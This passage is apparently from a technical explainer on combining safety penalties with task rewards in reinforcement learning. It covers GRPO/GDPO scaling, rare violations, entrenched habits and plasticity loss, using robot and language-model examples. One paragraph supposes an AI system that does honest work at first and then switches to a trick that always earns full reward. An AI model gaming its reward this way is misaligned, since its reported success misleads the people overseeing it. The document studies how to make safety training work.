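If no answer in the group breaks the rule, the penalty is the same for all of them and its effective weight is zero. Correctness then accounts for all the spread in the total reward, so its effective weight is 1, even if the designer gave correctness a weight of 0.05 and the penalty a weight of 0.95. Whenever the heavily weighted terms are equal across the group, GRPO scales the remaining differences to a standard deviation of 1.

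### Rare violations

Ties are common when violations are rare. If an answer breaks the rule with probability p, a group of G answers contains both violating and clean answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

as Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, point out for any reward with two values. The formula gives these shares of groups in which the penalty can teach the model anything:

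| Answers that break the rule | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 3% |

If one answer in 100 contains a violation, 92 per cent of groups of eight answers contain none. In those groups, only the other terms determine the update, however large the penalty is.

In the remaining groups, the effect of a larger penalty is limited. No answer in a group of eight can have an advantage below −2.47, however badly it scores. As the penalty on one answer grows, the advantages of the other seven all approach +0.35, whether or not those answers are correct. A huge penalty therefore overwhelms the task reward in 8 per cent of groups and has no influence in the rest. This may partly explain why larger penalties changed so little in the *TAP* experiments.

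With larger groups, more clean answers are compared with a violation, but the model still breaks the rule only about eight times in 800 answers. Choosing the prompts can have a larger effect. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer both correctly and quickly, and kept a prompt only if the sampled answers differed enough in speed and at least one was correct. If every answer in a group had been wrong, the model would have learned only to give wrong answers faster. For safety, the equivalent is to add prompts that provoke violations, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds of Safe RLHF.

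### Standardising each reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, first standardises each reward within the group, then applies the weights, adds up the results and rescales them across the whole batch of prompts. In the two-answer example, an answer that passes both tests now has an advantage of 1.41 before the final rescaling, and an answer that passes one has 0.71. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already reported that GRPO can improve one objective at the expense of the others, and proposed scaling each reward by its variance.

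The group of eight answers shows what this can do for a safety penalty:

| Answers | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before final rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct and clean | 1 | +1.21 | +1.29 |
| One correct but breaking the rule | 0 | −0.72 | −1.54 |
| Four wrong but clean | 0 | −0.72 | −0.58 |

GRPO discourages the rule-breaking answer exactly as much as a harmless mistake, while GDPO discourages it far more. GDPO also follows the assigned weights more closely when other terms are tied within a group, because its last step divides every group in the batch by the same number. A term with a weight of 0.05 therefore has only a small effect, even in groups where no other term varies.

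GDPO still leaves some ties. If every answer in a group satisfies exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, the standardised scores cancel and all the advantages are zero. A group without violations also gives GDPO no training signal about safety.

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model has to request the right software function in a fixed format. Over five runs with a small Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct formatting, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version distinguishes rewards of (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the model trained with it scored 0 per cent on correct formatting.

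In programming tests with rewards for passing test cases, keeping answers short and avoiding bugs, the two methods passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

### The easier reward comes first

The mathematics experiments paired a hard reward, 1 point for a correct answer, with an easy one, 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while its correctness score fell. Correctness later recovered under both methods, but more fully under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

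Liu and colleagues then tried to make a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, prioritise correctness by lowering the weight on length. Cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

Changing the condition for the reward worked better. The model now earned the length point only if its answer was also correct, which makes the length term a product of two scores. The table shows the results on AIME:

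| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Correct answers | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length rewarded always | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length rewarded always | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the unconditional length reward, both methods left the model less accurate on AIME than at the start. With the conditional reward, GDPO made the model more accurate and still removed most of the overlong answers. The conditional reward also made the effect of the weights more predictable, because the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the weight on length was lowered from 1 to 0.25. A designer could similarly give a task reward only to answers that follow a safety rule, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

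A required minimum can also protect the harder objective. Girgis and colleagues trained models on school-level word problems, using adjustable penalty weights to hold correctness near a target while rewarding short answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7 per cent of the problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average. A GDPO model answered 76.8 per cent correctly with an average of 127 tokens, so standardising the rewards separately had not stopped the reward for short answers from reducing accuracy.

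### Reweighting terms as the model learns them

GDPO keeps its written weights fixed even when a model has almost mastered one objective. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of such a term. Their method, SA-MRPO, measures saturation s as the average reward in the batch, on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible reward to 1 for the highest. After standardising each reward separately, it replaces the weight w with

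w(1 − s)^γ

Here γ controls the strength of the effect and is unrelated to the discount factor. At γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO.

The researchers compared the method with GDPO on five mathematics benchmarks in three configurations. Accuracy was higher in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and on AIME problems from 2024 it rose from 11.5 to 16.5 per cent for the largest model. The method did slightly worse on the easy objective of limiting answer length. It produced more overlong answers than GDPO in 10 comparisons, though never more than 1.7 per cent. Each configuration had only one training run. In programming, the method's programs passed more test cases on three of four benchmarks, but on two of those three, more programs crashed or failed to compile.

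Occasional violations of a length or format rule are usually acceptable, but for a safety rule the last 1 per cent of violations may be the ones that matter. Suppose that 99 per cent of answers in the batch keep the rule and half are correct. With γ = 0.75, a value the researchers used for one of their models, the penalty's weight falls to 0.03 and the correctness weight to 0.59. In the group of eight, the correct answer that breaks the rule then has an advantage of +0.48 instead of −1.54. Training would make that answer more likely, as it would at any γ above about 0.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has learned.

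Zheng and colleagues go in the opposite direction. They observe that under GDPO every group in which a reward varies contributes the same total of squared advantages, so a reward's overall influence depends on how many such groups there are. In the example with one violation in 100 answers, the penalty has about a thirteenth of the influence of correctness. Their method, DARA, multiplies the rarer signal by

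√(share of groups for the most active reward / share of groups for this reward)

up to a maximum of 5. For the safety penalty, the factor would be 3.6. In the main version, only positive advantages grow, so the model would learn more from the clean answers but no more from the violation itself.

The benefit appeared late in training, when overlong answers had become rare. On one model, GDPO took 142 steps to reach 99 per cent compliance with a length limit, while the two versions of DARA took 50 and 56. On another model, the methods hardly differed in how many steps they took to reach 80 per cent. Fixing the length weight at 5 throughout training also enforced the limit, but it reduced accuracy more.

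### Assigning each reward to the tokens it concerns

All these methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, even if one word caused the failure. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a database query that is well formed and runs, but uses "at least" where the question requires "more than". GDPO adds up the credit for format and for running and the penalty for the wrong result, then applies the sum to every token in the query.

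Their method, MRTPO, locates the relevant tokens by running the finished answer through the model twice. In one pass, the prompt includes the information that the checker for a given reward uses, such as the correct query or an error message. In the other pass, that information is missing. If the model's prediction for a token changes a lot between the passes, the token is relevant to that reward. With q as the size of the change, the token receives the reward's advantage multiplied by

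0.5 + 0.5 × (q / average q in the answer)

A token with four times the average relevance gets 2.5 times the usual advantage, and an irrelevant token gets half the usual advantage. The multiplier still averages 1 over the answer, so the method redistributes credit among tokens without adding any.

On database queries, average accuracy rose from 67.3 to 68.6 per cent for a smaller model and from 71.6 to 73.2 per cent for a larger one. The gain vanished when the researchers shuffled the multipliers among the tokens, which is good evidence that their placement matters. Gains over GDPO were larger on prompts with five to thirteen separate instructions, at 2.4 and 3.2 percentage points on a benchmark of instructions the models had not seen in training. In tool calling, the main benefit was faster learning. After ten training steps, the model used the required format in 97 per cent of test cases,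 compared with 2 per cent under GDPO, but final accuracy was similar.

The extra passes make each training step 10 to 20 per cent slower. The method also needs a checker whose information can be written down and linked to particular tokens, so Zhai and colleagues say it cannot divide up a reward for length. It would probably work for a rule against deleting files, where the penalty could apply only to the offending commands, as in *RLVP*. Harm that emerges from an answer as a whole would be harder to trace to particular tokens.

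### Combining separately trained policies

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, avoid adding the rewards together. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns the answers that fail on any of them. To choose each token, the system combines the scores that the policies give to every possible next token:

combined score = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz₋

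Each z is one policy's score, z₋ is the negative policy's score, and α and γ are weights. Suppose a task policy scores "comply" at 2 and "refuse" at 0, while a safety policy scores them at 0 and 3. If we leave out the negative policy and give the other two equal weights of 0.5, the combined scores are 1 for "comply" and 1.5 for "refuse", and the model refuses 62 per cent of the time. With weights of 0.7 on the task policy and 0.3 on the safety policy, it refuses 38 per cent of the time.

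The designer can change these weights after training, whereas changing a weight in GDPO, SA-MRPO or MRTPO requires retraining the model. In a tool-calling test, raising the weight of the correctness, format or length policy improved the corresponding score each time. An operator could also lower the weight of a safety policy after release.

With separate policies, a rare safety signal is no longer combined with the task reward in one advantage, but the safety policy still learns nothing from groups without violations. The objectives can still interfere with each other because the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix. Memory and computation grow with the number of policies, both in training and in use.

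On science questions, PRISM scored 62.7 overall for accuracy and format with the weakest starting model, while GDPO, the best alternative, scored 45.0. With the strongest model, PRISM led the best alternative by only 0.6 points.

### Experiments with a safety term

The experiments with GDPO, SA-MRPO, DARA, MRTPO and LightningRL had no safety term. Their rewards covered accuracy, length, format, working code, instruction-following or speed. Evidence on safety comes from a few other tests.

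Liang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, and scored it on three sets of prompts. On the set closest to the training data, the results were:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum of the rewards | 3.03 | 3.49 |
| GRPO on the product of the rewards | 3.02 | 3.48 |
| GDPO | 2.95 | 3.44 |
| PRISM | 3.17 | 3.65 |

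Standardising the two rewards separately brought no benefit here. Both rewards came from models that give graded scores, so complete ties were probably much rarer than with a yes-or-no rule. PRISM also led on the other two sets, though by smaller margins on the one built specifically for safety.

Girgis and colleagues tested separate standardisation with adjustable penalty weights in a gridworld with lava and a battery that runs down. They allowed a violation rate of 1 per cent for each hazard. When they added the terms before standardising, the agent almost never committed either violation. The written penalty weights had become small, but the effective weights were larger and fluctuated more. Standardising each term before adding them let the agent use the risk it was allowed, so in this case GRPO's rescaling had made the penalties too strong. *SafeDojo* (2026) also combines separate standardisation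 with adjustable penalty weights, for robots that learn inside a simulated world.

In a driving simulation it made them too weak. The researchers started from a model that had learned by imitating human drivers, then trained it with several kinds of reward. The fixed weights put 80 per cent on staying within the drivable area, 10 per cent on avoiding collisions, 5 per cent on driving in the right direction and only 5 per cent on a mixture of progress, comfort and similar goals. On real road scenes, the results were:

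| Training | Stayed in drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.84 |
| Fixed weights, terms added first | 64.3% | 88.7% | 0.97 |
| Fixed weights, terms standardised first | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.89 |
| Adjustable weights, terms added first | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.87 |
| Adjustable weights, terms standardised first | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.80 |
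| Adjustable weights, PPO | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.72 |

The car left the drivable area more often after training than before, even though staying inside it had 80 per cent of the written weight. It also made more progress. This is probably because, in many groups, the sampled routes either all stayed inside the area or all left it. The safety terms then gave every route in the group the same score, so the goals with 5 per cent of the weight controlled the whole update. Standardising each term first reversed most of the decline, but the car did better than the imitation model only when the weights could also adjust. PPO, which does not standardise within groups, had the fewest collisions and made the least progress.

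## Why one objective can be learned first and hold back another

One objective can get far ahead of another even when nothing rescales the rewards. An agent produces its own training data, so it learns most about what it already does. In a neural network, improving one skill can damage another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that these two effects together can make an agent learn one thing at a time, even when learning everything in parallel would be faster.

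### Two skills that share a parameter

Suppose a robot works in two buildings. It receives a reward of 1 for turning left in the first building, 1 for turning right in the second, and nothing for a wrong turn. Its policy has a separate weight for each building and a shared weight for its general preference between left and right. A successful right turn in the second building shifts the shared weight, so the robot also turns right more often in the first, where that is a mistake.

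Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of a correct turn in the two buildings. With exact updates and small steps, they change at the rates

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

dJ₂/dt = 2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

In each equation, the first term is the progress from successes in that building, and the second is the progress lost when training in the other building changes the shared weight. The factor J(1 − J) is small when J is near 0, where the robot almost never succeeds and gets little reward to learn from, and when J is near 1, where it almost always succeeds and has little left to learn.

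If the robot turns correctly 10 per cent of the time in the first building and 50 per cent in the second, J(1 − J) is 0.09 for the weaker skill and 0.25 for the stronger. The weaker skill changes at a rate of 0.0162 − 0.0225 = −0.0063, so it gets worse. The stronger one improves at a rate of 0.125 − 0.0225 = 0.1025. Under these equations, the weaker skill's success rate falls to about 8 per cent. It starts to recover only when the stronger skill's success rate has passed 81 per cent and the stronger skill's updates have become small.

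In what Schaul and colleagues call a winner-take-all region, one skill improves while every other stalls or gets worse. With two skills whose success rates are both close to zero, the weaker one declines if the stronger one succeeds more than twice as often. If starting points are equally likely to lie in any direction from zero, about 59 per cent of them fall in such a region.

The larger slowdown comes after the stronger skill has been learned. If the weaker skill has a success rate of 1 per cent by then, it improves more than 600 times more slowly than it would at 50 per cent. The total reward barely changes, so someone watching the learning curve could easily conclude that training has finished. In simulations that started with success rates adding up to 0.2, half of the runs hit a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than necessary. With eight skills, the robot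 typically learned a few together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

The plateaus disappear if the two skills don't share weights or if the training data doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. With a separate network for each situation, progress on one skill can't damage the other. If the agent chooses its training actions uniformly at random, it keeps seeing successes at the weaker skill however bad its policy is. Supervised learning, in which the network is told the right action, also avoids the plateaus, although the shared weight still causes interference.

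In the two-skill model, the only stable end point is perfect performance at both skills. Ray interference can therefore delay learning for a very long time, but it gives no reason to expect a permanent loss.

### When two terms score the same action

The components in this model are contexts, each with its own correct action, whereas the terms of a composite reward usually score the same action. When the courier robot picks a route, the delivery term, the step penalty and the vase penalty all apply to that choice. Separate networks would not resolve conflicts between these terms, because the robot can take only one route.

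What carries over is the dependence on current behaviour. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small update changes the average of a reward term by approximately

η × Cov(term, total score)

where η is the step size and the covariance is taken over the answers the model currently gives to a prompt, then averaged over prompts. A term improves if the answers that score well on it also tend to score well overall.

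Suppose a language model answers a question in one of two ways, equally often. One answer is correct but long and muddled, and scores 1 for accuracy and nothing else. The other is wrong but short and clear, and scores 1 for brevity and 1 for clarity. The covariance of accuracy with total reward is −0.25, so training makes the model less accurate. An answer that is correct, short and clear would score 3. But if the model gives that answer only 1 per cent of the time, the covariance is still −0.24, and accuracy falls at first even though the best answer is accurate.

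Lu and Jiang found this pattern when they trained small language models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Early in training, a Qwen2.5 model rewarded for accuracy alone scored 51 per cent, and the same model trained on all three rewards scored 47 per cent. By the end, the first had risen to 53.5 per cent and the second had fallen to 35.9 per cent. The comparison shows that the easier terms held accuracy back, but it does not test the effect of adding a term late, because all the terms were present from the start.

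The effect also depends heavily on the model. Lu and Jiang tried ten ways of combining the rewards. Accuracy declined in 18 of 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models, but in only 1 of 10 on a Qwen3 model. The covariance also doesn't explain every decline. On the mathematics problems it was almost never negative, yet accuracy fell from its peak. This can happen because the formula describes a single small step, not a whole training run.

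One remedy, COVER, raises a term's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. At the highest target tested, final accuracy rose from 35.8 to 43.5 per cent, while the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The method works best when a term declines gradually. It did not prevent a sudden collapse in a summarisation task, where summaries shrank to about four words or word pieces.

Safety and usefulness do not always conflict in this way. *ORPG* (2026) describes language models trained to be both useful and harmless, and measures the angle between the updates that each reward would produce. Through most of training, the updates pointed in broadly compatible directions and both rewards rose together.

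### The likelier behaviour takes over

An objective can also fall behind even when the objectives share no parameters. In July 2026 the AI safety research group Geodesic published a toy model of what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics. The model uses the policy-gradient update for a single decision, in which an action's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If two actions earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, but the more likely one gets the larger update, which makes it even more likely and widens the gap.

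Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, add a result about tied actions to Mei and colleagues' convergence proof. If two actions both earn the highest reward, and the steps are small and exact, the ratio of the more likely action's probability to the less likely one's always grows.

Their proof makes it possible to compute an example exactly. For each action, take v = exp(−θ), where θ is the action's score. The difference in v between two equally rewarded actions never changes, and the updates also leave the sum of all the scores unchanged. Suppose actions A and B earn the same reward, C earns less, and the policy starts with probabilities of 10, 5 and 85 per cent. Whatever the rewards are, the policy passes through these points:

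| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 34% | 11% | 54% |
| 58% | 13% | 29% |
| 73% | 12% | 15% |
| 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 94% | 4% | 1% |

B gains probability at first because it is better than C. Later it loses probability to A, although the two always have the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how tied actions end up sharing the probability, but here the two constants determine it. As C's probability approaches zero, its score falls without limit, so the sum of A's and B's scores must rise without limit. The fixed gap in v stops B's score from rising beyond a certain point, so A ends up with all the probability.

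Suppose a robot can do a task carelessly (A) or carefully (B), and the reward function has no term for care. Training then tends to eliminate whichever action was rarer at the start. No reward is lost, so the designer would see no sign of this in the training statistics. If B was the rarer action and the designer later adds a penalty for carelessness, B becomes the better action, but the robot now hardly ever tries it.

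Geodesic also considers unequal rewards. In one example, an AI system can either do its tasks honestly and succeed on 80 per cent of them, or use a trick that always earns the full reward. If the trick is rare enough at the start, the system learns honest work first. With enough training it switches to the trick, because the trick earns more. An early habit can thus hold back a harmful behaviour as well as a safe one, and in both cases exact learning eventually overcomes the habit.

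Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same feedback loop in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They call it irreversible and say the sizes of the first updates determine which action wins. That is too strong when rewards differ, because a better action slowly catches up, as it did after the unlucky start in Mei and colleagues' example.

### The courier's slow switch of routes

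The courier robot shows how long catching up can take. Suppose the designer first trains it with a vase penalty of w = 1. The short route is then worth 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 and the long route 6. A robot that starts by taking each route half the time, with a learning rate of 0.1, needs only about 300 updates to cut the long route to 1 per cent of its runs. (The option of stopping is left out here.)

The designer then raises w to 12. The short route is now worth 8 − 2.4 = 5.6, so the long route is better by 0.4. If the robot takes the long route 1 per cent of the time, its average return is 5.604, which is 0.396 less than the long route's return. The long route's score then rises by η × 0.01 × 0.396, or about 0.004η. If the robot took each route half the time, the average would be 5.8 and the score would rise by η × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1η. The long route's score therefore rises about 25 times more slowly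 when the robot rarely takes that route.

The next table shows how many exact updates the robot needs, at the same learning rate, before it takes the long route half the time:

| Share of runs by the long route when the penalty rises | New penalty of 12 | New penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 33 |
| 1% | 1,350 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 12,700 | 2,500 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting share makes the switch between routes take eight to ten times longer. Early training therefore takes much longer to undo than to do. After 300 updates with the low penalty, the robot needs another 1,350 just to return to an even split. Raising the penalty to 20 makes the gap between the routes five times larger and the switch five times faster. A larger penalty can therefore make up for a late start, but if it is too large, the robot may stop delivering.

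It is harder for a real robot, which has to estimate these values from its own runs. With w = 12, a run by the short route returns 8 if no vase breaks and −4 if one does, while the long route always returns 6. The short route therefore looks better in four comparisons out of five, although its average return is 0.4 lower. The robot needs nearly 600 runs by the short route before the standard error of its average return falls to 0.2, half of that difference. It also has to try the long route. If it has a 1 per cent chance of doing so on each run, there is a 37 per cent chance that it never does in 100 runs.

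Chance can also determine which habit forms. Geodesic simulated an agent learning from samples, starting with two equally good actions that it was equally likely to choose. With small batches and large steps, different runs ended with very different behaviour, depending on which action the agent sampled early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the variation.

Designers can speed up the switch by making the robot try the neglected behaviour, as uniform exploration does in Schaul and colleagues' model. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) reports a related result for training a policy on its own reward-weighted outputs. This training converges to the best action if every action starts with a nonzero probability, and data from a different policy can speed it up under certain conditions.

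Sinha and colleagues instead change the reward, dividing it by the probability of the outcome so that rare outcomes earn more. This cancels the probability factor in the update. On a grid with four equally good goals, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the modified version kept visiting all four. But the method aims to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. The two routes have returns of 6 and 5.6, so the robot would take the longer, safer one only 52 per cent of the time. This keeps the robot trying the safer route early in training, which is useful, but a designer who wants no breakages would have to switch back to the ordinary reward later.

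### When a network stops learning from new data

In the models so far, the agent could learn the neglected behaviour if it had enough experience of it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) describes agents that have the experience but can't learn from it. The paper defines the primacy bias as overfitting to early experience that damages later learning.

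Their agents keep past experience in a replay buffer, a store of earlier steps that the algorithm samples repeatedly. In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated it 100,000 times on those points and then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, the agent still had not recovered. Nobody would train a robot like this in practice, so the experiment shows only that such damage is possible.

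In a more realistic experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, performed poorly. The researchers then gave all the data it had collected to a new agent with a freshly initialised network, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent's poor performance was therefore due to its network rather than its data. In another task, an agent reached its goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts but made no progress in learning how to reach it.

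Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. They tested it with three algorithms:

| Algorithm and tasks | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots learning from images | 569 | 762 |

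The scores are averages over the middle half of the results. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step, and more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates. In a task where the agent already did well without resets, adding them brought no major benefit and caused brief drops in performance.

The reward function stayed the same throughout these experiments, so they show that early data can hold back later learning, but only suggest that early reward terms might. If a designer adds a penalty late and then resets the network, they would also have to recompute the old rewards in the replay buffer to include the penalty, because the buffer normally stores each reward as the agent received it. Otherwise the new network would relearn the old behaviour. Performance also drops after each reset, so a robot might break vases that it had already learned to avoid.

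### What causes the loss of plasticity

Researchers call a network's ability to keep learning its plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown, though inactive neurons and growing weights often accompany it. Agents without replay buffers can lose plasticity too. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated ant trained with PPO learned to adjust its gait as the friction of the ground changed, but became worse at adapting as training continued.

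*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to fit its training data, from primacy bias. A network with a primacy bias may fit new data but generalise from them worse than a fresh network would, because it keeps using features it learned for the old task.

Part of their explanation is the size of the weights. In networks where multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, what matters is the size of an update relative to the weights. For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is

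η / ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size during training, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter. For Adam, a widely used training algorithm, it falls to a half. Lyle and colleagues scale the weights back to their original size and temporarily raise the learning rate, which helps the network replace old features without erasing everything. The increase has to be temporary, because fine adjustments need small steps. The method improved generalisation in image classification and reinforcement learning, among other tests.

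Earlier work by Hussing and colleagues, reported in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026), instead attributes the primacy bias to value estimates that grow out of control early in training, when the agent has tried few actions. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested both explanations by training simulated robots with noisy sensors. They measured plasticity by giving the network a new set of small random corrections to learn and recording how much of the error it could remove in a fixed number of steps.

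Plasticity fell most early in training. Resets helped on the two harder tasks of the three, and their relative advantage grew as sensor noise increased. In the hardest settings, however, unstable value estimates did more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity. Each result is based on five training runs per method. GRPO has no value network, so it can't have unstable value estimates.

Resetting a language model's parameters to random values would erase everything it has learned, and there is usually no replay buffer to relearn it from. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gentler method for agents that train on stored data before they start to act for themselves. The method trains a new, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy, then continues with the new network. This preserves the behaviour and restores some ability to change.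 The new network would also copy any unsafe behaviour, so a later penalty would still have to remove it.

### Easy and hard problems in language models

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, applied the idea to language models trained with rewards from a fixed rule. They began with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, whose initial training they could control. The more unevenly the digits appeared in that training, the longer reinforcement learning took to master the rare ones.

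They then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems of different difficulty. Training on hard problems raised the reward very little. The researchers also measured coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On a set of olympiad problems, the results were:

| Training | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
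| All problems | 67.9% |
| Easy problems only | 66.4% |
| Hard problems only | 69.9% |

The gain from training on hard problems is small, and coverage fell slightly on one of the two other test sets. When the researchers trained the model four times longer on hard problems, it solved more and more of those it couldn't solve at the start. But it also lost the ability to solve some easier ones, so its total coverage dropped. The hard problems came late in training, and progress on them partly displaced what the model had learned earlier.

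Earlier reward training does not always slow later learning. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), copies of a model learned later tasks faster if their earlier rewards had depended on their answers, and copies whose rewards had not depended on their answers lost little of their ability to learn. We don't yet know whether this holds for large models, but it counts against a general rule that a network's first reward uses up its capacity to learn from the next.

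### What would make a delay permanent

The three mechanisms support different claims about crowding out:

| Mechanism | Why the later objective lags | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ray interference | Learning one skill damages another, which then produces little reward to learn from | Delay |
| Rich-get-richer dynamics | The agent rarely tries the better behaviour | Delay, if the better behaviour earns more |
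| Primacy bias | The network can't make good use of new data | Lasting weakness |

In both toy models, exact learning eventually reaches the best policy, so a permanent loss needs another cause. The simplest is that training ends too soon. If the courier takes the long route in 0.1 per cent of runs when w rises to 12, and the designer stops training after 5,000 updates, the courier will still take the short route nearly every time. It would need another 8,000 updates to take the two routes equally often.

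Sampling noise can make the delay much longer, because an agent may never try the better behaviour in a limited training run. Lost plasticity can stop an agent from learning even when it has the right experience, so it is the most likely cause of a permanent loss. But resets restore learning, so the loss may be permanent only if the network is never reset.

If an agent ignores a penalty added late in training, its designer can test for these causes by training a fresh network on the same data, with the penalty included in the stored rewards. If the fresh network learns the safer behaviour, the old network was the problem. If it also fails, the designer can make the agent try the safer behaviour more often. To check for interference between skills that belong to different situations, Schaul and colleagues suggest training a separate network on each skill from the same data. They also advise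 looking at individual training runs, because averaging many learning curves tends to hide plateaus.

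## Penalties present from the start of training

A penalty present from the start of training can make it harder for an agent to learn the task, just as an early task reward can make it harder to learn to avoid a penalty. An untrained agent fails far more often than it succeeds, so it usually receives many penalties before its first reward for success. If doing nothing avoids the penalties, the agent may learn to do nothing.

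### The courier that stops at once

So far, the courier robot has chosen between routes it already knew. Suppose instead that an untrained robot wanders for 8 steps, delivers half the time and breaks a vase half the time. Its average return, without discounting, is

0.5 × 10 − 8 × 0.5 − 0.5w = 1 − 0.5w

where w is the vase penalty. Stopping at once returns 0, so the robot does better to stop whenever w is above 2. But the long, safe route beats the short one only when w is above 10. Any constant penalty large enough to make the safe route the best policy therefore also teaches a beginner to stop.

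With w = 12, wandering returns −5. If the robot starts by wandering in half its runs and stopping in the other half, about 110 exact updates at a learning rate of 0.1 are enough to cut wandering to 1 per cent of runs. It then makes one delivery in 200 runs, compared with one in four at the start. The long route would still return 6, but the robot can discover it only by practising, which it now rarely does.

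Unlike the robot with an entrenched habit in the previous section, this one is right to prefer stopping, because at its present level of skill nothing else it can do is worth more. The largest penalty at which moving still beats stopping rises as the robot improves:

| Robot | Runs with a delivery | Steps | Runs with a broken vase | Largest penalty at which moving beats stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
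| Untrained | 50% | 8 | 50% | 2 |
| Half-trained | 80% | 7 | 30% | 15 |
| Trained on the short route | 100% | 4 | 20% | 40 |

This is the reason to use a weight schedule, in which the designer keeps w below 2 while the robot learns to deliver, then raises it above 10. By the time the robot is half-trained, it can keep learning to deliver even with a penalty of 12.

### Finding the term that holds the agent back

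When a robot stands still, its total reward doesn't reveal which term is responsible. Value decomposition, the method by which MacGlashan and colleagues give each term its own value estimate Qᵢ, helps here. Their algorithm adjusts each action in the direction in which the overall value Q rises fastest. A term's influence is the amount by which this adjustment would change without the term:

influence of term i = η‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

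Here η is the step size, ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, and Q₋ᵢ is the overall value with term i left out. Since Q is a weighted sum, a term's influence equals η times its weight times the slope of its own estimate. Suppose the falling penalty has a slope of 0.6 and the reward for moving forward has a slope of 0.2. With equal weights and no other terms, the falling penalty has 75 per cent of the influence.

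MacGlashan and colleagues applied this measure to a simulated two-legged robot on a course with obstacles and pits, where a robot acting at random is far more likely to fall than to walk. Early in training, the falling penalty had more influence than the reward for forward progress. The agent did not move, and its predictions of forward progress were close to zero. As the agent improved, the reward for forward progress came to have more influence than the penalty.

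They then started the weight on falling at 0.01 and raised it towards 1 over about a million updates. Across ten trials, agents trained this way made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 updates than agents with a constant weight of 1. The constant-weight agents also learned good policies eventually, so the early penalty delayed learning but did no lasting harm.

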